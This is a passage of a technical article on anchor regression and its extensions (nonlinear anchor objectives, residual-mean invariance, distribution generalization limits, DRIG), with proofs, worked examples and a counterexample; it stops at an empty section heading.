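# Nonlinear, distributional and neural-network extensions of anchor regression and their guarantees

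## Linear anchor regression and why its guarantee is exact

Anchor regression is a method for predicting an outcome under conditions that differ from those in the training data. It fits a linear rule by least squares and adds a penalty on errors that vary with an observed variable, the anchor. The anchor drives differences within the training data, and is often just a label for the hospital, day or laboratory each observation came from. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method and proved that, if the data come from a linear system, the penalised training error equals the largest error the rule can make over an explicit set of changes to that system. A user can therefore calculate this worst-case error before seeing any test data. The proof is short, but one step needs the predictor to be linear, and how much of the guarantee carries over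 to other predictors depends largely on that step.

### Predicting in a new environment

The training data are divided into environments, which are groups of data collected under the same conditions, such as at one hospital. Each patient's data include predictors X and an outcome Y. The fitted rule must then predict Y from X alone at a hospital that contributed no training data.

*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem on intensive-care records from nine databases. One of its examples is vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure in any hospital. Their use is also associated with higher mortality, because clinicians give them to severely ill patients, but that association depends on treatment policy. Where clinicians prescribe vasopressors freely, many recipients will be only moderately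 ill, and a model that learned this association elsewhere will overstate their risk.

Severity of illness, to the extent that the records miss it, is a hidden confounder, an unobserved variable H that affects both the predictors X and the outcome. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (Oberst, Thams and colleagues, 2021) gives smoking habits and socioeconomic status as further examples, since both influence present and later health, may be missing from the data, and can vary with place and time. Confounding does not in itself harm prediction. Least squares uses X partly as a clue to H, which lowers the error in the training hospitals but can raise it when the link between X and H changes.

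Reasoning about such changes requires a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable in terms of its causes and noise. Jakobsen (2021), in *Causality and Generalizability*, uses the equation Y = cX + ε to contrast this with an ordinary statistical model. The statistical interpretation specifies only the joint distribution of X and Y, while the causal interpretation also implies that intervening to raise X by one unit raises Y by c, because the intervention leaves the mechanism behind Y unchanged. Observational data alone cannot establish the causal interpretation, so the user must assume it.

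Economists have long used instrumental variables to estimate causal effects despite hidden confounders. An instrument shifts the predictors X, is independent of the hidden confounders H, and affects the outcome Y only through X. The changes it causes in X are therefore unrelated to H, so the effect of X can be estimated from how Y responds to them. The standard estimator, two-stage least squares, first regresses X on the instrument, then regresses Y on the predicted values of X.

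A hospital label makes a poor instrument because hospitals admit different patients and measure different things, so the label affects H and Y by routes that bypass X. Anchor regression makes weaker assumptions. No other variable in the model may cause the anchor, but the anchor may act on the predictors, the outcome and the hidden confounders. Under these assumptions the fitted coefficients do not in general have a causal meaning, which is often acceptable to a user who wants predictions.

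### The estimator

Suppose all variables have mean zero. Write r = Y − bᵀX for the residual of a linear rule with coefficients b, and Πr for the part of the residual that a linear regression on the anchor A predicts. Anchor regression chooses b to minimise

E[(r − Πr)²] + γ E[(Πr)²].

The two parts of the residual are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add up to the ordinary squared error. The same objective is therefore

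E[r²] + (γ − 1) E[(Πr)²],

which is squared error plus (γ − 1) times the anchor penalty. Londschien and colleagues use this second form, and it is the easier one to carry over to other models. Oberst and colleagues write λ for γ − 1, so settings from their work need a one added before anyone compares them.

At γ = 1 the penalty vanishes, leaving ordinary least squares. At γ = 0 the objective ignores the part of the residual that the anchor predicts, which is equivalent to regressing A out of both X and Y and fitting what is left. Statisticians call this partialling out or adjusting for A. As γ goes to infinity, the solution tends to two-stage least squares, provided that estimator is unique. Analysts who worry about differences between hospitals often add the hospital as a covariate. Bühlmann and Ćevid (2020), in *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity*,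 point out that this corresponds to γ = 0, the opposite of what a large γ does.

For discrete environments the formula becomes more concrete. A regression of the residual on environment labels predicts, for each observation, the average residual in its environment. Let μₑ(b) be that mean residual in environment e, σₑ²(b) the variance of the residual around it, and wₑ the share of the data from e. The objective, as Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, writes it, is then

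Σₑ wₑ σₑ²(b) + γ Σₑ wₑ μₑ(b)².

The variance terms measure how noisy the predictions are within each hospital, and the mean terms measure how far they are systematically too high or too low there. Raising γ increases the weight on systematic error without changing the weight on noise. An intercept can be handled either by centring X, Y and A beforehand or by adding a constant column to both X and A, and both methods give the same answer.

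To compute anchor regression, one multiplies the data for X and Y by I + (√γ − 1)Π, where Π now also denotes the n × n matrix that projects onto the columns of the anchor data, and runs ordinary least squares on the result. With hospitals as the anchor and γ = 9, this moves every hospital's averages three times as far from the overall mean and leaves the spread within hospitals unchanged. Rothenhäusler and colleagues therefore describe the transformed data as artificial data from a perturbed system. They also warn that the p-values and confidence intervals from this regression are not valid.

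On a finite sample, anchor regression estimators coincide with the K-class estimators of econometrics, which date from the 1950s, before the family was used for robustness. Bühlmann and Ćevid explain that K-class estimators served mainly to reduce the large and sometimes infinite variance of two-stage least squares. Jakobsen noticed the match and wrote a thesis that includes a proof that general K-class estimators are themselves robust to bounded interventions on exogenous variables, meaning variables that nothing else in the system causes.

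### The theorem

Stack all the variables except the anchor into one vector, W = (X, Y, H). The structural model is

W = BW + MA + ε.

The matrix B holds the effects of these variables on one another, M holds the effects of the anchor on each of them, and ε is noise with mean zero. If I − B is invertible, as it always is when the causal diagram has no loops, the system has the unique solution W = (I − B)⁻¹(ε + MA).

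At test time, a vector v replaces MA as the additive term in the structural equations. This shift reaches other variables through the effects in B. B and the distribution of ε stay the same. v may be fixed or random, as long as it is independent of ε.

The robustness set, meaning the shifts over which the theorem controls the error, is

C(γ) = { v : vvᵀ ⪯ γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ }.

The symbol ⪯ between the two matrices means that, for any direction u, the squared size of the shift along u is at most γ times the average squared size, along u, of the shifts that the anchor produced in training. The allowed shifts form an ellipsoid whose shape depends on the training data, and the user sets its scale by choosing γ. Since γ multiplies squared sizes, γ = 5 covers shifts up to √5 times as large as those in the data, as Bühlmann and Ćevid note.

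The theorem of Rothenhäusler and colleagues is that, for every coefficient vector b,

E[(r − Πr)²] + γ E[(Πr)²] = sup over v in C(γ) of E_v[r²],

where E_v is the expectation under the shift v. (For random shifts, E[vvᵀ] replaces vvᵀ in the definition of the set.) Because the equality holds for each b separately, minimising the left side minimises the worst case on the right, and the value of the objective is the worst-case error itself. Even least squares comes with a guarantee of this kind: at γ = 1 it is the best linear rule against shifts no larger than those in training.

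The proof has five steps. This is Londschien's version, which also exhibits the worst shift.

1. *Split the residual.* The residual r is a linear combination of the entries of W, with weights −b on X, 1 on Y and 0 on H, and W is linear in the noise and the shift. Hence r = wᵀε + wᵀMA in training and r = wᵀε + wᵀv under a shift, where w = ((I − B)⁻¹)ᵀ(−b, 1, 0). The vector w depends on b and on the system, but not on the shift.

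2. *Match the parts to the training data.* The anchor is uncorrelated with the noise, so a regression of r on A picks up wᵀMA and nothing else. Therefore Πr = wᵀMA and r − Πr = wᵀε.

3. *Expand the error under a shift.* The noise has mean zero and is independent of v, so the cross term vanishes and E_v[r²] = E[(wᵀε)²] + E_v[(wᵀv)²]. By step 2 the noise term equals E[(r − Πr)²], whatever v is.

4. *Bound the shift term.* For a fixed v in C(γ), the definition of the set gives (wᵀv)² ≤ γ wᵀM E[AAᵀ] Mᵀw, and by step 2 the right-hand side is γ E[(Πr)²]. A random shift obeys the same bound on average.

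5. *Reach the bound.* Let K = γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ and take v* = Kw / √(wᵀKw). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that v* lies in C(γ), and (wᵀv*)² = wᵀKw, which is exactly the bound. If wᵀKw is zero, v = 0 does the job.

The key step is step 1, where the residual under a shift v splits into a noise part and a linear function of v. The noise part is the same under every shift, so the training data determine its size. The shift part scales with v, so the small shifts in training determine the effect of larger shifts in the same directions. With a nonlinear predictor, this split generally fails because the effect of a shift depends on the noise in X.

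The proof needs weaker assumptions than the original model makes. Rothenhäusler and colleagues take ε and A to be independent, but Londschien shows that zero correlation is enough, so noise levels may differ between environments. The proof doesn't require normal distributions, and the user doesn't have to know which variable causes which. With one-dimensional A, X and H, Rothenhäusler and colleagues count 512 possible causal diagrams in their model class, including those with feedback loops. The same theorem holds for all of them as long as I − B is invertible.

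The relation between the test shift and the noise matters more. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) notes that the worst-case identity relies on the two being independent. If a new hospital raises the dose of some drug by a fixed amount for everyone, the shift is additive and independent of the noise. If it raises the dose most for patients who are sicker than their records suggest, the shift is correlated with the noise, so the cross term in step 3 does not vanish and the true error can exceed the computed worst case.

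### A worked example

Let A, H and ε be independent with mean zero and variance 1, and let

X = A + H,  Y = H + ε.

X has no effect on Y. The two are correlated only because H feeds into both, and A is a valid instrument. The residual of the rule bX is

r = (1 − b)H + ε − bA.

The noise part is (1 − b)H + ε and the anchor part is −bA, so the objective is (1 − b)² + 1 + γb². Setting its derivative to zero gives b = 1/(1 + γ). If a shift v replaces A, the error becomes (1 − b)² + 1 + b²v².

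| γ | b | Training error | Error at a shift of squared size 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (partialling out) | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 1 (least squares) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 1.82 | 1.9 |
| ∞ (two-stage least squares) | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Least squares has the lowest training error by definition. At a shift of squared size 9, its error more than doubles, while the error of the rule with γ = 9 rises from 1.82 to 1.9. This is the rule's largest error over all shifts in the set, and it equals the training objective at γ = 9, since 0.81 + 1 + 9 × 0.01 = 1.9.

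Anchor regression with γ = 9 has a training error 0.32 higher than least squares, and it predicts better only when the squared shift exceeds about 2.3. The causal answer b = 0 has error 2 under any shift of X, but it predicts better than γ = 9 only when the squared shift exceeds 19. So even when the true causal effect is known, it is not the best coefficient for prediction under moderate shifts.

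An example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues makes the same point for a predictor that does affect the outcome. A takes the values −1 and 1, X = A + H + noise and Y = X + 2H + noise, so the causal coefficient is 1. Two-stage least squares recovers it, while least squares gives about 1.67 and partialling out gives 2. Under a shift of 1.8 in X, the errors are 5.0 for the causal coefficient, 4.66 for least squares and 6.24 for partialling out. Anchor regression with γ = 3.24, the square of the shift, gives a coefficient of about 1.38 and an error of 4.24.

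Causal coefficients can do even worse when the anchor acts on the hidden confounder H. In a companion example with shifts in H, the direct causal effect has a larger error at every shift strength than partialling out, least squares and anchor regression with γ = 5. The causal effect is stable under interventions on X, but the shifts here act on H.

### Choosing γ, and what no γ covers

The theorem concerns population expectations, and a finite sample weakens the penalty. Londschien shows that the squared average of nₑ residuals exceeds the square of the true mean residual by σₑ²(b)/nₑ on average. Part of the penalty therefore falls on noise rather than systematic error. With environments of equal size, the effective γ cannot exceed the number of observations per environment, however large the nominal γ. For example, with 50 observations in each, a nominal γ of 50 acts like one of about 25.

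γ can also be interpreted without a causal model. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that if X, Y and A are jointly normal, the anchor objective equals a quantile of the expected squared error given the anchor, and γ is the same quantile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The 95 per cent quantile corresponds to γ of about 3.84. In the worked example, if A is normal, the rule with γ = 9 has an expected error above 1.9 only when A is more than three standard deviations from its mean, which happens about 0.3 per cent of the time. Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise against setting γ from this formula because real data are seldom normal. They recommend cross-validation that holds out whole levels of the anchor instead.

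Choosing γ, by any method, means guessing how large the test shift will be relative to the shifts in training. Shifts in directions in which the anchor never moved the training data are outside the robustness set for every γ.

The missing directions can matter a lot. In the worked example, the anchor moved only X. If the test environment instead raises H by 3 and leaves A at zero, the error is 10(1 − b)² + 1, which is 3.5 for least squares and 9.1 for γ = 9. The penalty makes the error much larger because the penalized rule puts little weight on X, which is informative about H in this environment.

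Partial coverage can also be less obvious. If a single anchor moves one predictor by one unit and a hidden confounder by two, the set contains only shifts that keep this one-to-two ratio, which excludes a shift in the predictor alone. Similarly, Oberst and colleagues find that a noisy proxy for the anchor gives no more protection than least squares against shifts in directions the proxy does not capture. More generally, *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) shows that the worst-case error of every predictor it considers, including anchor regression and least squares, keeps growing with the strength of shifts in unseen directions, though at different rates.

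More anchors would cover more directions, but Rothenhäusler and colleagues caution that an anchor whose shifts never recur at test time makes the rule needlessly conservative.

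## What survives when the predictor is nonlinear

The anchor objective does not require a linear predictor. A user can define the residual as r = Y − f(X) for any function f and minimise the same expression.

Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, proposed this estimator to combine the anchor penalty with random forests, neural networks or any other regression method. The objective equals the worst-case error over the robustness set when f is linear, but this generally fails when f is nonlinear, and the true worst case can then be many times larger than the objective.

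### Where the proof breaks

Keep the structural equations linear and change only the predictor. A shift v, after passing through the effects in B, then adds some amount s to X and some amount t to Y. Let X₀ and Y₀ be the values without a shift, and let r₀ = Y₀ − f(X₀). The residual under the shift is

r_v = r₀ + t − [f(X₀ + s) − f(X₀)].

If f(x) = bᵀx, the bracket equals bᵀs, which is the same for every patient. The residual therefore splits into noise and a linear function of v, which is step 1 of the linear proof. If X is one-dimensional and f(x) = cx², the bracket equals 2cX₀s + cs². The first term multiplies the shift by the noise in X, and the second is proportional to the square of the shift.

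The later steps then fail too. Step 3 relied on the noise term having the same size under every shift, but 2cX₀s spreads the residuals further apart as s grows. The cross term in that step may also be nonzero, because r₀ and X₀ can be correlated. Step 4 bounded the shift part by γ times its squared size in training, which works only if the shift part is proportional to v.

The split still holds if f is linear in some features of X and every shift adds a fixed amount to those features. CIRRL is a method for learning such features.

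### A counterexample

Let A be −1 or 1 with equal probability, let H be standard normal, and let ε have mean zero and variance τ², all independent. Let

X = A + H,  Y = H² − 1 + ε.

X has no effect on Y, and A is a valid instrument. X is A plus noise and Y is noise alone, so the system also satisfies the conditions of the linear theorem, which therefore holds exactly for linear rules. The two noise terms depend on each other through H, but the proof does not require independence. When a shift v replaces A, the rule bX has error b²(1 + v²) + 2 + τ². Anchor regression therefore sets b = 0 for every γ and always predicts zero, with error 2 + τ² under any shift.

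Now allow a quadratic, f(x) = k + bx + cx². The mean residual given A is −(k + 2c + bA), and the anchor objective works out to

2(1 − c)² + 4c² + b² + τ² + γ[(k + 2c)² + b²].

The bracket multiplied by γ is zero when b = 0 and k = −2c. The remaining terms are smallest at b = 0 and c = 1/3. Both can hold at once, so for every positive γ the fit is

f(X) = (X² − 2)/3,

with a training error of 4/3 + τ². Raising γ changes nothing, because both mean residuals are already zero.

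If A takes some other value a, the residual of this fit is

(2/3)(H² − 1) − (2a/3)H + (1 − a²)/3 + ε.

The middle term is the mixture of shift and noise that the linear proof excludes. The table gives the resulting mean and variance of the residual. It omits τ², which adds the same amount to every variance and error.

| A | Mean residual | Residual variance | Error of the quadratic fit | Error of predicting zero |
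|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 1 | 2 |
| ±1 (training) | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2 |
| ±2 | −1 | 2.67 | 3.67 | 2 |
| ±3 | −2.67 | 4.89 | 12 | 2 |
| ±5 | −8 | 12 | 76 | 2 |

The robustness set for γ = 9 includes A = 3. If the linear theorem applied, the error there would be at most 4/3 + τ². The actual error is 12 + τ², six times the error of predicting zero when τ² is small. The quadratic is worse than predicting zero once |A| exceeds about 1.47, and its error eventually grows with the fourth power of the shift. A user could not detect this from the training data alone, where the quadratic has the lower error and a penalty of exactly zero.

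### Residual-mean invariance

The penalty still controls one thing, the average residual at anchor values like those in training. In the published version of the article, Bühlmann (2020), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, states this for a very general system:

X = h₁(A, H, ε_X),  Y = f₀(X) + h₂(A, H, ε_Y),  H = h₃(A, ε_H).

The functions can take any form, and A and the noise terms are independent of one another. As γ goes to infinity, the penalty forces the residual to be uncorrelated with the anchor, provided some available predictor achieves this. Bühlmann therefore considers the set of functions f with

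E[r] = 0 and E[A r] = 0.

The proposition also assumes that the covariance matrix of A is positive definite, meaning that no component of the anchor is constant or redundant, and that the mean residual is a linear function of the anchor, E[r | A] = μ + αᵀA. Under these conditions, every f in the set has residual-mean invariance, meaning that its mean residual stays the same when an intervention sets A to any fixed value a.

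The proof is short.

1. Since E[r] = 0, the constant μ must equal −αᵀE[A], so E[r | A] = αᵀ(A − E[A]).

2. Since E[A r] = 0, averaging over the anchor gives 0 = E[A E[r | A]] = Cov(A) α. The covariance matrix is positive definite, so α = 0. Then μ = 0 as well, and the mean residual is zero at every anchor value.

3. No other variable in the system causes A. Setting A to a therefore has the same effect on the other variables as observing A = a, and the mean residual under the intervention is also zero.

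This is much weaker than the corresponding result for linear systems. Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved, and Bühlmann restates, that if a linear rule's residual in such a system is uncorrelated with the anchor, the residual has the same distribution under every shift in the directions the anchor moves, so the rule's error is constant too. In the nonlinear case only the average residual is constant. A model can be right on average at every hospital and still make far larger errors at some hospitals than at others.

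The linearity hypothesis is restrictive when the anchor is continuous. If A in the counterexample is instead standard normal, the best predictor of Y among all functions of X is (X² − 2)/4, and its mean residual at A = a is −(a² − 1)/4. This mean residual is symmetric around a = 0 and therefore uncorrelated with A, so a penalty based on a linear regression on A is zero. Every γ of at least 1 then gives the same fit, whose error is 1.5 + τ² on average but about 7.4 + τ² at A = 3. Here residual-mean invariance fails even at anchor values that occur in training.

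Bühlmann acknowledges that when the mean residual is a curved function of A, the penalty removes only the linear part. The approximation is more likely to be good if the anchor acts linearly on the other variables and f is not too far from linear. For strongly curved cases, Bühlmann suggests penalising the correlation of the residual with a class of functions of A.

The linearity hypothesis holds automatically when the anchors are environment labels. An analyst usually encodes m environments as m − 1 dummy variables, each equal to 1 in one environment and 0 elsewhere, and any list of m averages is a linear function of those dummies plus a constant. Bühlmann's corollary is that, for discrete anchors whose levels all have positive probability, every f in the set has a constant mean residual under every intervention on A. The only remaining requirement is that the set is not empty.

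The claim about "every intervention" needs a restriction when the anchor is discrete. The linear formula for the mean residual then holds automatically only at the m combinations of dummy values that occur in training. Bühlmann remarks that an intervention on a discrete anchor simply changes the value of the dummy, so setting a dummy to 5 when its observed value was 1 has five times the effect. The formula need not hold at 5, because the training data contain no average to match there.

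The counterexample shows that the formula can fail for amplified dummies. A dummy D that is 0 when A = −1 and 1 when A = 1 encodes its two environments, so A = 2D − 1. The quadratic fit has a mean residual of zero in both environments and meets every condition of the corollary. Setting D to 2 gives A = 3, where the mean residual is −8/3. The corollary therefore covers the levels seen in training and random mixtures of them, but not amplified dummies.

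Bühlmann tested anchor boosting, which fits the nonlinear objective with boosted regression models, in a simulation with dummy variables amplified threefold. He reports results consistent with those for continuous anchors. The true function in that simulation was linear apart from two bounded steps, which is a favourable case for extrapolation.

The set of functions that satisfy the two moment conditions can also be empty. If X = H and Y = A + H, no function of X can remove the effect of A on Y, so some correlation between residual and anchor remains at any γ. Bühlmann shows that the set is not empty when A is an instrument and Y = f₀(X) + h(H, ε_Y), because Y − f₀(X) is then independent of A. But functions other than f₀ may also satisfy the conditions. In the counterexample, f₀ is zero, and c(X² − 2) satisfies them for every c.

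Adding a third environment at A = 0 would fix this for quadratics, because only a constant then has the same mean residual in all three. It would not be enough for cubics, since X³ − 4X has mean a³ − a at A = a, which is zero at −1, 0 and 1. The more flexible the predictor, the more environments are needed to rule out functions that are right on average in training and wrong elsewhere.

### A bound for new mixtures of known environments

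Residual-mean invariance does not bound the error. The error can be bounded for any f, linear or not, if the test data come from the training environments in different proportions, as when a hospital network keeps the same hospitals but each hospital's share of the patients changes.

Let environment e have share wₑ in training and qₑ at test time, and suppose the distribution of X and Y within each environment stays the same. Suppose also that no share grows by more than a factor 1/α, where α is between 0 and 1:

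qₑ ≤ wₑ/α for every e.

Within environment e, the mean squared error is the residual variance plus the squared mean residual, σₑ²(f) + μₑ²(f). The test error is the average of these with the new weights:

R_q(f) = Σₑ qₑ σₑ²(f) + Σₑ qₑ μₑ²(f).

The squared means cannot be negative, so replacing qₑ by wₑ/α in the second sum can only increase it. Hence

R_q(f) ≤ Σₑ qₑ σₑ²(f) + (1/α) Σₑ wₑ μₑ²(f).

The first term is the residual variance, averaged with the test weights, and the second is 1/α times the anchor penalty. With γ = 1/α, the anchor objective for discrete environments has the same second term but averages the variance with the training weights wₑ.

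The bound and the objective are thus equal exactly when reweighting leaves the average residual variance unchanged. If the residual variance is the same in every environment, this holds for all reweightings, and the objective gives a finite-radius guarantee, a proved limit on the error over all shifts up to a stated size. With γ = 5, for example, it limits the error for any test population in which no hospital's share has more than quintupled.

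Suppose four hospitals each supply a quarter of the training data. Their mean residuals are 1, −1, 0 and 0, and the residual variance is 4 at each, so the training error is 4 + 0.5 = 4.5. With α = 1/2, no hospital may supply more than half of the test data, and the objective at γ = 2 is 4 + 2 × 0.5 = 5. A test population split equally between the first two hospitals also has an error of 5.

With α = 1/4, the objective rises to 6, but the true worst case is still 5. The bound is exact only if every environment with a nonzero mean residual can reach its maximum share at once. That is impossible here, because the first two hospitals would each have to supply all of the data.

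Unequal variances are a more serious problem, because they can make the objective lower than the test error. Suppose the first two hospitals have a residual variance of 6 and the other two have a variance of 2. The average is still 4, so the objective at γ = 2 is still 5, but the test population split between the first two hospitals now has error 6 + 1 = 7. Replacing the average variance with the largest one, max σₑ²(f), restores the bound, which is 7 in this example.

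In a linear system whose noise is independent of the anchor, a linear rule has the same residual variance in every environment, so the condition holds automatically. The condition usually fails with a nonlinear f because the shift interacts with the noise in X. Users should therefore check residual variances by environment before interpreting the objective as a worst-case error.

The argument extends to continuous anchors if the test density of A is at most 1/α times its training density and the distribution of X and Y given A stays the same. The penalty must then use the full conditional mean of the residual, E[r | A], because a linear regression on A can miss part of it, as in the example with a normal anchor.

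Reweighting cannot create a new environment. In the counterexample, the error is 4/3 + τ² at both A = −1 and A = 1, so it is the same for every mixture of the two. The bound is correct but does not apply to A = 3.

### When generalization beyond the training data is possible

A different method might succeed where the anchor penalty fails. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, ask when the training distribution contains enough information for any method to find a predictor with nearly the lowest possible worst-case error. Their main model is

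X = g(A) + ξ_X,  Y = f₀(X) + ξ_Y.

The noise terms ξ_X and ξ_Y both depend on the hidden confounder H, so they may be correlated, but they are independent of A. Test distributions come from a set of interventions on X or on A. For a model M in a class of candidate models, let R_M(f) be the largest mean squared error of f over those interventions.

Several models can produce the same training distribution and still disagree about what an intervention does. The definition of distribution generalization takes this into account. It holds if, for every η > 0, there is a single function f* with

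R_M(f*) ≤ inf_f R_M(f) + η

for every candidate model M that matches the training distribution. In other words, one predictor must be close to the best possible in every model that the data cannot rule out. Linear anchor regression meets this standard for bounded shifts without identifying the causal function f₀, because the training data determine the worst-case error of each linear rule directly.

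In most of their results for nonlinear predictors, Christiansen and colleagues assume that the training distribution determines f₀ on the support of X, roughly the range of values X takes in training. They also restrict how an intervention on X can involve the hidden confounder H. Either every intervention preserves H's contribution to X, as an additive shift does, or at least one intervention makes X independent of H. In the second case, f₀ has the lowest possible worst-case error.

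Some restriction of this kind is necessary. Suppose an intervention sets X to a multiple of H. The training data determine how H affects X and Y but not the scale of H, so they don't determine how large X will become. Christiansen and colleagues prove that, in a simple linear model, any coefficient except the causal one can then have an arbitrarily large error.

Within these restrictions, the sufficient conditions depend on what the intervention changes and where X ends up.

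| Intervention on | Test values of X | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| X | inside the training support | the data determine f₀ on the support |
| X | outside the training support | the same, and values on the support fix each candidate function everywhere |
| A | inside the training support | the data determine f₀ on the support, and g at the training and test values of A |
| A | outside the training support | all of the above |

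For additive shifts, the proof gives a way to construct the test data. If the data determine f₀ and g, they also determine the noise terms X − g(A) and Y − f₀(X) and their correlation. An analyst can then apply the shift to X, recompute Y, and look for the function with the lowest worst-case error on the resulting distributions.

The counterexample satisfies these conditions if the candidate functions are quadratics. Since X = A + H, subtracting A from X recovers H. If X had a quadratic effect on Y, the relation between Y and H would differ between the two environments, but it does not. The data therefore show that X has no effect on Y. The anchor penalty does not detect this because it compares only the average residual in each environment.

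This extra information is enough to find the best quadratic for shifts that replace A by any value between −3 and 3. It is approximately 0.045(X² − 7.5), and its worst-case error of about 1.91 + τ² is slightly lower than that of predicting zero. The anchor fit's error of 12 + τ² is therefore a failure of the penalty, since the training distribution contained enough information to do much better.

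Flexible predictors can fail the second condition in the table, extrapolation. Polynomials of a fixed degree satisfy it whenever X takes enough distinct values. Differentiable functions that continue as straight lines outside the support also satisfy it, and Christiansen and colleagues make this assumption in their estimator, NILE. The class of all continuous functions does not satisfy it, and they prove an impossibility result for that class.

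Suppose the interventions move X into an open region outside its training support. Then for any continuous predictor f and any number c, however large, there is a model that matches the training distribution and under which the worst-case error of f is at least c above the best achievable. This holds even if the data determine f₀ on the whole training support.

The proof constructs such a model. It takes a small region outside the training support that X enters with probability p under some intervention. It then defines a new causal function that equals f₀ on the training support and f + K in the small region, with the two pieces joined continuously. The training distribution stays the same because X never enters the region in training. Under the intervention, f is off by K whenever X lands in the region, which adds roughly pK² to its error. The new causal function has only the error due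 to ξ_Y. The gap between the two errors can be made arbitrarily large by increasing K.

Strictly, the theorem does not apply when X is normal, because a normal variable can take any value. But a finite sample covers only a bounded range, and Christiansen and colleagues point out that predicting beyond that range still requires a constraint on the functions. In the counterexample, X exceeds 3 in half of the data at A = 3 but in only about 1 per cent of the training data, so a flexible model would have little data from which to predict half of its test cases.

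A limit on how steep the functions can be gives a weaker, approximate guarantee. Let L be the largest slope allowed, and let δ be the greatest distance from any test value of X to the training support. If at least one intervention makes X independent of H, a function that agrees with f₀ on the support has a worst-case error above the best achievable by at most

4δ²L² + 4δL √Var(ξ_Y).

For interventions that preserve the confounding, Christiansen and colleagues prove a similar bound with constants 12 and 32 in place of the two 4s. It applies to a function that minimizes the worst-case error under one model that matches the training data. With δ = 0.5, L = 1 and a noise variance of 1, the earlier bound is 3 and this one is 19. Both shrink to zero as the test data approach the training support, but the second is uninformative unless the distance is very small.

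Shifts to new anchor values raise a further difficulty, even if f₀ is linear. If g can be any continuous function, the training data do not limit how far an unseen value of A moves X. Christiansen and colleagues prove that, under hidden confounding, every predictor other than f₀ can then have an arbitrarily large error, while f₀ itself is not the best choice. They cite this result as part of their argument that anchor regression extends to nonlinear settings only under strong assumptions.

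The same problem arises with a categorical anchor when the test data come from a category that was absent from training, such as a new hospital, because X may then fall outside its training support. Christiansen and colleagues note that generalization is possible without identifying f₀ if every test category appeared in training. In that case, the training data contain the distribution of X and Y in each category, and only the proportions of the categories are unknown.

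## Choosing the shifts to guard against: changes in variance and rare shifts

With a linear predictor, a user can guard against shifts outside the anchor ellipsoid and still know the worst-case error exactly. One extension, DRIG, also learns from environments that differ in variance, treating extra variance in an environment as a shift that could grow at test time. Another, CVaR anchor regression, gives more weight to large shifts that occur in only a few environments. It treats extra variance as noise and guards only against changes in averages.

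### Changes in variance

The anchor penalty depends on the environments only through their mean residuals. Suppose two hospitals give the same average dose of a drug, but doses vary far more at one of them. If nothing else differs, every linear rule has the same mean residual at both hospitals, so anchor regression gives the least-squares fit however large γ is.

Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, proposed DRIG (distributional robustness via invariant gradients), which compares errors instead of mean residuals. Let Rₑ(b) be the mean squared error of the rule b in environment e, and let environment 0 be a reference environment, the one with the smallest disturbances. DRIG minimises

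R₀(b) + γ Σₑ wₑ [Rₑ(b) − R₀(b)].

At γ = 0 this is least squares on the reference environment alone, and at γ = 1 it is least squares on the pooled data. A larger γ puts more weight on any increase in error over the reference environment, whether it comes from a change in means or in variances.

For the guarantee, let Z = (X, Y) and suppose that Z = BZ + εₑ in environment e. The vector εₑ contains the noise, the shift and the influence of hidden confounders. Its distribution may differ between environments in any way, while B stays the same. Let Sₑ = E[εₑεₑᵀ], which is the covariance of εₑ plus the outer product of its mean with itself. At test time a vector v replaces εₑ, and the robustness set is

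{ v : E[vvᵀ] ⪯ S₀ + γ Σₑ wₑ (Sₑ − S₀) }.

The proof is shorter than for anchor regression. The residual of a linear rule is uᵀεₑ for some vector u that depends on b and B, so its mean squared error in environment e is uᵀSₑu. Substituting this into the objective gives uᵀ[S₀ + γ Σₑ wₑ (Sₑ − S₀)]u. No v in the set gives the rule a larger error, and a v whose second moments equal the matrix in brackets gives exactly this error.

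Because v contains the noise as well as the shift, the proof has no cross term that must be zero. A shift may therefore be correlated with the noise, provided the total second moments stay within the bound. But if some noise term has the same size in every training environment and at test time, the bound rules out any new correlation with it.

To compare the two methods, suppose the shifts are additive, so that εₑ = ε + δₑ with δₑ independent of ε and δ₀ = 0. For γ above 1, the DRIG bound then exceeds the anchor bound by

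(γ − 1) Σₑ wₑ Cov(δₑ).

If every δₑ is a fixed vector, this term is zero and the methods coincide, as long as the data are centred on the reference environment. If the shifts are random, DRIG protects against a larger set of shifts than anchor regression. With two environments, raising γ in anchor regression strengthens protection in at most two directions, however many variables the intervention changed. Shen and colleagues show that DRIG can strengthen protection in all directions if the intervention affected every variable.

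A small change to the earlier worked example shows the difference. Let X = δₑ + H and Y = H + ε, where H and ε have variance 1, with two equally weighted environments. In the reference environment δₑ is zero, and in the other it is random with mean zero and variance 2. Every rule bX has a mean residual of zero in both environments, so anchor regression gives b = 0.5 for every γ. The DRIG objective is (1 − b)² + 1 + γb², the same as the anchor objective in the original example, so γ = 9 gives b = 0.1. At a shift of squared size 9, the DRIG rule has an error of 1.9 and the anchor rule 3.5. In the reference environment the anchor rule does better, with an error of 1.25 compared with 1.81 for the DRIG rule.

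If the extra spread in X comes from a fault in one hospital's equipment that will never get worse, DRIG has this drawback without any offsetting benefit. The user cannot tell from the data whether this is the case.

The guarantee is for linear rules in linear systems, and the journal version, *Causality-oriented robustness* (Bühlmann, Shen and Taeb, 2025), has "in linear structural causal models" in its subtitle. Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025) address this limitation in *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* by learning features first.

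### The reference environment

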